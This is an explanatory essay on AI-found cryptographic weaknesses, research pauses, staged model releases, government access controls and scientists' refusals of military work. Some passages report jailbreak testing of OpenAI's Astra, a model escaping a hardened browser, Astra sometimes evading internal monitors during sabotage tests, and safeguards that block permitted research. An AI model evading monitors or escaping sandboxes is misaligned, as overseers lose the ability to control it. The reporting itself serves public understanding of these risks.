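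The review group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, using the highest security level each application can support and combining schemes that depend on different mathematics. It also expected others to improve the attack soon. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, was more critical of the standards. He had long asked why NIST didn't accept larger keys in return for less structure, and thought the result had borne out his fears. He and the group agreed that there was no imminent danger.

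Aaronson had heard about the result before its release. When readers of his blog asked about it, he refused to lie and said he was almost certain the rumours had some basis. He added that he had heard worse rumours that he could neither trace nor rule out. People on social media accused him of spreading rumours, and one demanded that his university dismiss him. Aaronson replied that he had told the truth as well as he could, and wondered why Anthropic had not released the paper once people were talking about it.

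He avoided deceiving anyone, but he also passed on alarming claims he could not support. Participants are put in this position when a briefing doesn't cover what they may say in public. Agreed wording, or an earlier release date to use if the news leaked, might have spared him the choice.

Another of the people briefed, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title to prove he knew it. According to Aaronson, Michael DeBono then recovered the title by using two AI models to guess plausible ones. This was possible because a hash hides a text only if the text is hard to guess, and the title was made of standard technical terms. Adding a long random string to the title before computing the hash would have kept the title secret.

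### Weaknesses without methods

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, and revealed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting systems in current use. Eight large technology companies backed the advice. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that he had been briefed and that people should assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Elliptic-curve systems are a common alternative to RSA and use shorter keys. According to a report that Tsai quotes, British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat".

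In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had told the government promptly, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

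| | HAWK and reduced AES | Lattice results | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | 28 July | 30 November | 2 and 5 December |
| System affected | A candidate nobody had deployed, and a cut-down cipher | Structured lattices, including the type NIST's standards use | Some of the cryptography now protecting the internet |
| Who knew beforehand | HAWK's designers, the US government, some companies | Selected cryptographers, for two weeks | The US government, later some companies |
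| What outsiders can check | Full papers, and working code for HAWK | The mathematical results | Nothing about the attacks |

The companies sensibly disclosed less as the danger to working systems increased, but outsiders therefore can't judge how serious the December findings are. The review group had the lattice results, so it could explain why an alarming headline meant little for the standards in use. People deciding how fast to replace RSA have only a government agency's word that they must hurry and the companies' word that there is no immediate threat. Both may be true, because replacement takes years. The secrecy also didn't prevent alarm. The price of bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve cryptography, fell sharply after the NSA's announcement.

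### What the NSA reportedly asked for

Neither the NSA nor the companies have publicly confirmed a pause in research, and the evidence for one comes from journalists' unnamed sources. Reuters reported on 6 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Reuters' two sources said that Google's work had almost stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. This could still be consistent with the lattice release in November if Anthropic had finished the research earlier.

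VandeHei also reported in Axios the same day that the administration had asked the labs to pause, but said it was unclear whether all of them had. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) says the *Financial Times* had reported two days earlier that the NSA wanted further research confined to small teams cooperating with the agency.

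Reuters' sources also described three rules that the NSA was considering:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit how far commercial customers could use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at significant code-breaking results.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them, or how widely they would apply.

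The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It said it was helping companies protect their technology and staff from foreign spies. However, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The agency's general denial could be sincere even if it had asked for a pause in one field.

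OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention a pause in their joint statement. They wrote that they test models for cryptographic ability because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and they cited with approval the argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. But they confirmed that they were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

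Anthropic soon published details of its restrictions. Its usage policy now forbids customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems on which that cryptography relies. The safeguards apply to every customer, including those Anthropic has vetted for security work. According to Grubbs, the company expects them to affect fewer than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus model, but admits that they may block permitted work, including the design of new ciphers and some number theory. They could still affect a large share of cryptographers' sessions.

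### Who should decide

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that researchers who design a new cipher have to look for attacks on it, and that many of those attacks would probably work on older ciphers too (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*). Somebody therefore has to decide in what order people test, replace and disclose things, and "who sees what when". Altman thinks government officials were right to make that decision themselves because cryptography is so important to national security.

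Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further on 8 December. He suggested that some AI capabilities, including the ability to break encryption, may be so dangerous that only government institutions and national laboratories should have them. Nine years earlier, Microsoft had criticised the NSA for stockpiling the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue, an exploit that was stolen from the agency. Keeping code-breaking models inside government would reduce the number of places they could leak from, but would not make those places secure.

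Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but thinks the remedy could be catastrophic for public research. Engineers need AI models to understand new attacks, find vulnerable systems and design replacements, so restrictions would slow the migration the government is asking for. Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that small firms and independent researchers will not get. Some academics would move to Europe, others would join AI companies and work in secret, and strong students from abroad would study elsewhere.

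He also argues that the NSA could get the control over independent cryptography that it has wanted, at various times, for half a century. The proposals would give it a stronger hold than it had in 1981, when authors could ignore its review because they needed only pencil, paper and an ordinary computer. If advanced cryptanalysis comes to depend on models from three or four companies, the agency could restrict it by persuading those companies, without approaching any authors. The reported proposals also include no equivalent of the 1981 appeal committee.

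Castro, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that restricting researchers who look for weaknesses would leave American consumers, companies and the government more exposed. Castro holds that secure encryption depends on open research combined with responsible disclosure.

Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academics, and considers careful disclosure essential when a finding threatens systems in use. But it opposes slowing the research, arguing that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. The article mentions Duality Technologies, a company Goldwasser co-founded that sells products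 for computing on encrypted data. The company has an interest in public confidence in cryptography, though her argument does not depend on that.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports government control but doubts that a pause in research can achieve much for long. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Mowshowitz replies that governments can largely ban this kind of mathematics in practice. He estimates that a pause would gain between a few months and a year or two. Meanwhile, general AI progress makes encryption easier to break, so undiscovered weaknesses would accumulate and could emerge quickly once research resumed. He thinks only slowing AI as a whole would gain more time.

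### Does a pause gain time?

The important quantity is how long people keep using a cipher after a rival learns to break it. Suppose an American lab finds a weakness in a cipher that a bank uses. The bank needs 24 months from that day to replace the cipher, and a rival would find the weakness independently after nine months, so the bank is exposed for 15 months. If the rival instead steals the lab's result after three months, the bank is exposed for 21 months. If the probability of such a theft is *t*, the expected exposure is 15 + 6*t* months.

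If the lab pauses before making the discovery, there is nothing to steal, but the bank gets no specific warning and may start late. If it starts *d* months late, its exposure is 15 + *d* months, and the pause helps only if *d* is less than 6*t*. Even if there is a 50% chance of theft, a delay of more than three months makes the bank worse off. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a supporter of the pause has to believe both that theft is likely and that companies will migrate almost as quickly without knowing what is wrong.

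The second belief is reasonable for RSA and elliptic curves. The NSA has already told everyone to replace them, so another attack on them might add little urgency. The companies also can't unlearn what they have found. Protecting existing results from theft requires security and restricted access, and pausing new research doesn't help with that. A pause would also help little if a rival stole the model, because the rival could then repeat the search.

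How much time a rival needs is uncertain. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and complained that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. The investor Nic Carter put the lag at six to nine months for open-weight Chinese models, and Mowshowitz put it at about 12. OpenAI and Anthropic gave themselves up to seven months from their statement to finish migrating, and most organisations will be slower. Those two companies should finish in time if the lag is a year, but may not if it is 90 days. Many hospitals and banks will not finish even within a year.

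The time a rival needs to find a particular weakness can differ from its lag in general ability, because the rival might be working on other problems or might already have found the weakness. The public warnings also narrow a rival's search to a few kinds of cipher.

Some cryptographic discoveries have stayed secret much longer than others. IBM's designers discovered a powerful technique called differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Academics did not publish it until about 1990. British government mathematicians worked out the idea of public-key cryptography in 1970, but Diffie and Hellman published it independently six years later. These secrets lasted while very few outsiders worked on cryptography, and none of them had an AI model that could search for such discoveries for a week without supervision.

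The case for a pause is weakest for the post-quantum systems that companies are being urged to adopt. If Anthropic had not studied lattices in 2026, companies would have built the new standards into their products without knowing that the extra structure carried a risk. They can now choose larger parameters or combine two schemes while they are already changing their systems. If this weakness had been found in 2030, they would have had to migrate twice. Yet Anthropic's new safeguards cover attacks on post-quantum systems as well as on older ciphers.

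Confining the work to small, cleared teams, as the NSA reportedly wanted, would preserve some of the early warning. But the agency would get the warning first, and it can use weaknesses that nobody else knows about. Independent reviewers could check that it passed on what defenders needed. American clearances are normally open only to citizens, so requiring them would probably exclude many of the foreign cryptographers best able to check this, including some members of the group that assessed the lattice results.

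## Limiting who can use a new AI model

Confining code-breaking research to a few cleared teams would be a strict form of the limits AI companies already place on their most capable models. A company can let some people use a model before others, or release it to everyone with its most dangerous abilities blocked.

Limiting who can use a model is more flexible than withholding a paper. Almost nobody benefits from a paper while it stays unpublished, and once it is published anyone can use it for anything. Fermi could not have let a friendly laboratory use his graphite measurement without revealing it. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can let a software maker use it to search for flaws, monitor that use, and cut off access if something goes wrong. The company loses this control if someone steals the weights or if it publishes them, and it has no control over competitors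 who train similar models.

### From training to general release

The details vary, but a cautious release of a model with strong hacking skills usually goes through five steps:

1. Testers measure what the model can do, for example by giving it known flaws to exploit or a simulated company network to break into. They may also test a version without safeguards, which could otherwise hide an ability.
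2. The company compares the results with a threshold, which it should have written down before anyone saw them.
3. Selected users get access. They are typically organisations that defend important software.
4. Engineers prepare safeguards for everyone else. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add separate programs called classifiers that check what goes in and out, and monitor accounts for misuse.
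5. The company releases the model widely, sometimes keeping the riskiest abilities for users it has vetted.

The company's own researchers do most of this work. They choose the tests and judge whether the safeguards are good enough, but their employer wants to sell the model.

### GPT-2 and the conference impact statements

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt at a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others. In February it published a paper and the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Meanwhile, outside partners studied how people might misuse the model.

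By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Staging the release may not be the reason, since the model may never have been very dangerous. Critics had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and academics complained that they could not check the claims or study defences without the full model. The restriction had already failed in August, when two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

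AI conferences tried to get researchers to consider harm earlier. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, although reviewers could not reject a paper for its statement alone. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) found that the statements in a sample varied in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Ashurst and colleagues (2022) collected all the statements and concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance. NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist in 2021. Authors wrote the statements after finishing their research, and the statements did not limit who could use the results.

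### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, some Reddit users recalled GPT-2 and asked whether this was marketing again, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI, which had mostly been guessing what people might do with GPT-2. Anthropic's testers had watched Mythos Preview find and exploit zero-days on its own in major operating systems and browsers.

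Anthropic describes the release in the model's system card, a document that covers its tests and decisions. Before letting staff use an early version widely, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, the first time it had run such a check. Internal use began on 24 February. On 7 April Anthropic gave the model to its Glasswing partners, for defensive work only. The 11 outside launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

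According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction. Under that policy, the company had judged the catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research to be low. It restricted the model because of its hacking skills. When a policy's thresholds do not cover the danger people are worried about, the decision depends on the judgement of whoever runs the company.

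Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked for public evidence that Mythos Preview was as capable as Anthropic claimed. On a combined index of about 15 tests, mostly of writing exploits, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Its advantage at finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded serious flaws at 262 per cent above the 2025 level, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability. Outsiders already had other models that were good at finding flaws, so the restriction mattered most for exploits.

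On 9 June, nine weeks after the partners got access, Anthropic released two successors. *Behold Mythos!* describes how selected partners got Claude Mythos 5, while paying customers got Claude Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards.

### OpenAI's "critical" rating for Astra

OpenAI did have a written threshold for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is "critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

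- It can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so the testers built another test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

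OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold for a "critical" rating, the first of its models to do so, and released it two days later. OpenAI's rules allow the release of a "critical" model if it has stronger safeguards. OpenAI decided that it had built these during a delay of several weeks, and it did not need anyone outside the company to agree.

OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities for most users. Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of "alpha testers" got full access, including the US government and companies in an existing trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

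OpenAI tested the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and classifiers or account monitoring may stop an attacker when the model does not refuse. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

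The safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI warned that they might interrupt defensive security research and even long tasks unrelated to security.

### Removing a skill before publishing the weights

A developer cannot monitor people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, or withdraw the model later, so it has to make any changes before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, made changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights on 4 November 2026. It had announced the model on 23 October.

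*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during the later stages of training. Its developer, Moonshot, traced this rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward. Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks, then compared the resulting model with a version trained without these cuts. Each model had three attempts to make a program with a recently disclosed flaw run code of the model's choosing, given the program's source code and a short hint.

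The uncut version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the published version solved 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent, and a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek solved 85.7 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Most of the hacking ability seems to come from programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

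According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limits the open models Moonshot can publish, but the limit loosens whenever a competitor releases a more capable closed model. Someone who downloads the weights could probably also restore some of the missing hacking ability by training the model on security data.

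### The government's part

Until the summer of 2026, American companies mostly decided for themselves who could use their new models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It instructs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, which the director of the NSA uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and the government helps choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

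Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which the order had not mentioned, to bar Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 had been public for three days. According to Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible jailbreak of Fable 5's limits on security tasks, which the company considered a narrow problem. Both models returned on 1 July, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare.

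On 26 June, while both Anthropic models were still switched off, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations, under pressure from the administration. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors.

Several critics argue that these measures amount to licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and notes that the administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. Under the order's wording, no company needs permission to release a model. But officials shut down one company's product three days after launch, which gives its competitors a strong reason to ask first.

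A proper licensing system might be an improvement, because it would normally tell companies what they had to show and let them challenge a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the June decision followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds, and came only after customers had started using the model. Because of the government's existing quarrel with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether safety was the motive. The government also did not publish its directive. An article in Just Security argues that mandatory permits would need a basis in existing law or a new law from Congress. Researchers who want mandatory review would therefore have to persuade legislators, and could offer them a public test with a stated threshold, which the June decision lacked.

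In October 2026, China also proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities.

### How long a head start lasts

Limits on access are meant to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction for this reason and expected similar abilities to spread before long. How soon they spread depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind.

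In mid-2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far leading open-weight models were behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and as well on the networks as one released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind.

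Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar figure for October. The lag is shorter for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this lag on 3 December by finding when a public closed model had first reached the same score.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
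| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the leading American model | 177 days |

If open-weight models trailed Mythos Preview by the hacking lag of four to seven months, they would have matched it between August and November 2026. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so open-weight models that kept to the old trend would need another seven months and catch up between March and June 2027. AISI cautioned that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

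Even the longer period is short compared with the years some organisations take to replace old systems. But a well-staffed software maker can fix many flaws in that time, so the head start is most useful to the companies that were already best at defending themselves.

Limiting access to Astra does not prevent attacks that a weaker model can help create. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

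The estimates also cover only publicly available models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may reach the same scores earlier in private. Moonshot had a version of K3.1 Pro that solved 90.5 per cent of its hacking tasks, and leaving it unpublished did not stop people inside the company from using it. Criminal gangs usually depend on models that others release, but states with their own AI laboratories do not, so limits on access give much less protection in a conflict between major powers.

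### Who gets access

Someone has to choose who gets a head start. The 11 launch partners for Mythos Preview were all based in the United States, and some of them sell security products in competition with companies that were left out. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, argues in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models prevent a single company from controlling access to the technology, as one once tried to do with the web. Mozilla also gained from restricted access, because it was one of the organisations that used Mythos Preview early. It judged the model to be as capable as elite security researchers.

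These two positions are compatible because a short delay for one dangerous ability does not require permanent control over everything a model can do. The executive order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. That would spread the benefit more widely, at least within the United States.

Independent researchers also complain that they cannot check what companies tell them. Some people disputed Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, seemed equally good on hacking tests. Epoch AI later found that some of those results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version partners received in April was much better. Outsiders with access could have cleared this up sooner. AISI had access and tested the April version. Giving a few more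 outside testers the same access would add little risk, but they would need to be free to publish their findings without the company's approval.

The government's early access raises a harder problem for relations between states. Under the executive order, the NSA, which also spies on foreign systems, helps run the process that gives the government a head start of up to 30 days. The order requires limits on how the government uses a model during that time but does not specify them. A rival government cannot tell whether the NSA is testing the model or using it to collect zero-days. If it assumes the NSA is collecting them, it has a reason to deploy its own models sooner.

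## Refusing military work or setting conditions on it

Limits on who can use a model rarely keep it from the armed forces of its developer's home country. The US government, for example, was among the first to get full access to Astra. Researchers who object to military uses therefore have to refuse the work or bargain over it. An individual can decline or leave a job without anyone's agreement, but this withdraws only one person's labour. Employees acting together can press their employer to give up a contract, if the employer needs them enough. A company can also accept a contract with limits written into it, but the customer has to agree to those limits and keep to them.

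### Wiener and Rotblat

During the Second World War, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote a paper for the US government that was useful for guiding missiles. When a researcher at an aircraft company asked for a copy, Wiener refused and published his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* in the January 1947 issue of *The Atlantic Monthly* (Wiener, 1947). He wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, supplying scientific information was not necessarily innocent, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He said he would publish no more work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

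In the letter, Wiener concedes that the researcher could get the paper from the government, which owned it, and calls his refusal a protest "pro forma". He wanted to raise the question publicly, and he drew other scientists' attention to the letter so that they could make their own decisions. According to Strand, in *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, Wiener made national news that month by cancelling a talk at a computing symposium because the military was paying for it. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but of "limited utility".

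American missile development went ahead. In the 1950s, a committee named after Wiener's friend John von Neumann recommended a stronger effort on ballistic missiles. One of its members, Jerome Wiesner, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (1986) that the air force had been reluctant until then. General Curtis LeMay had complained that missiles lacked a bomber pilot's loyalty. The air force's preference for bombers probably delayed missiles more than any scientist's refusal to work on them.

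The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project while it was still under way. He had joined the British team at Los Alamos in 1944, fearing that Germany would build a bomb first. *Rotblat Account* describes a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

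Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. They conceded that the dossier was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. Colleagues who might have shared his objection therefore never heard it, and the bomb was ready for its first test less than seven months later.

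Rotblat's account may be too simple. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" but "no less noble", and *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that Rotblat's own papers contradict parts of the story. James Chadwick, who led the British team, also thought Rotblat's return would clearly benefit British nuclear physics.

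Rotblat thought that most scientists at Los Alamos had no scruples about the work. Others had scruples but stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, hoped it would end the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. The fear about careers was reasonable. When Rotblat later gave up nuclear physics for medical physics, Chadwick warned that this would prevent his election to the Royal Society, which did not elect him until he was 86. Rotblat's influence on arms control came from decades of talking to scientists on both sides of the Cold War, rather than from leaving the project.

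### Pledges and oaths

An oath is meant to make individual refusal normal, so that nobody has to work out the reasons alone. According to Müller's *The History of Digital Ethics* (2022), the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker called for a Hippocratic oath for scientists in 1968. Students at the University of Buenos Aires organised a symposium on disarmament in 1988 that produced such an oath, and science graduates there were still taking it more than 20 years later.

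Lemarchand (2010), in *Ciencia para la paz y en beneficio de la humanidad*, collected proposals for such oaths and found that they appeared most often when the world had the most nuclear warheads (70,586 in 1986). The most likely explanation is that fear of war produced both the oaths and the wider pressure for disarmament. The timing is not evidence that an oath has ever prevented a weapon from being built.

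A doctor who breaks professional rules can lose their licence, but most programmers do not need one. Müller notes that the American electrical and telephone industries won an exemption from the rule that engineers must be licensed, which may have influenced computing. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, has had conduct guidelines since 1966, but it cannot stop anyone from working.

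Scientists can also combine a pledge with measures that others can check. At the Buenos Aires symposium, the physics societies of Argentina and Brazil jointly condemned work on nuclear weapons and proposed that inspectors visit nuclear sites in both countries with the societies' technical help.

### Google and Project Maven

The best-known success for employees came at Google in 2018. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, which could help the military choose targets. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reported that Gizmodo had revealed Google's part in it that March. Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking Google to cancel the work and promise never to build "warfare technology". The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when it became public, according to The New York Times' *Google Workers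 Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, and eventually over 4,000. Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter* records that about a dozen employees resigned in May.

After the protest, Google decided not to renew its Project Maven contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The protest changed what Google did for several years, but Project Maven continued with other contractors, including the data-analysis company Palantir, so the military still got the technology.

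Google removed the pledge on weapons from its website in February 2025. In April 2026, more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. Their main technical objection, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, was that classified networks have no connection to the internet, so Google could not monitor how its models were used and would have to trust the military. Signatures rose to about 1,000, but Google signed a contract allowing "any lawful" government purpose.

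*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why the second protest failed. Layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining position, and after 2018 Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. Some employees did not know about the contract. Google could also point to competitors that had signed similar terms. By then it had far more defence business to lose, including a share of a $9 billion cloud computing contract.

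Pressure from outside the company may have helped at OpenAI, which had accepted a similar deal a few weeks earlier. Employees objected, at least one senior staff member resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher quoted by Nolan, thought that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, contained some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, though outsiders had not seen the whole OpenAI contract.

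Several people left Google over its military work that year. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes the two months that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, spent trying to prevent the deal. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned in October over contracts with the American and Israeli militaries (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Unlike Rotblat, she explained her reasons publicly at the time. She told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*). Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns.

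Few of the employees who signed these letters resigned. In 2018, about a dozen of the 4,000 signatories did, or 0.3 per cent, whereas 42 per cent of opponents of autonomous weapons work said in the 2021 survey that they would resign or threaten to. The comparison is rough, because Maven analysed video rather than firing weapons, and Google gave in before most employees had to decide whether to resign.

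### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic accepted military work but set conditions on it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

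According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see directly how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak or because an official told it.

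In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and he also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. Legal experts quoted by Nolan make a similar point, noting that the government can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and have an AI system combine it. A contract that permits every lawful use therefore provides little protection where the law has gaps.

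On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise, he said, the government would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Hegseth also said that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns.

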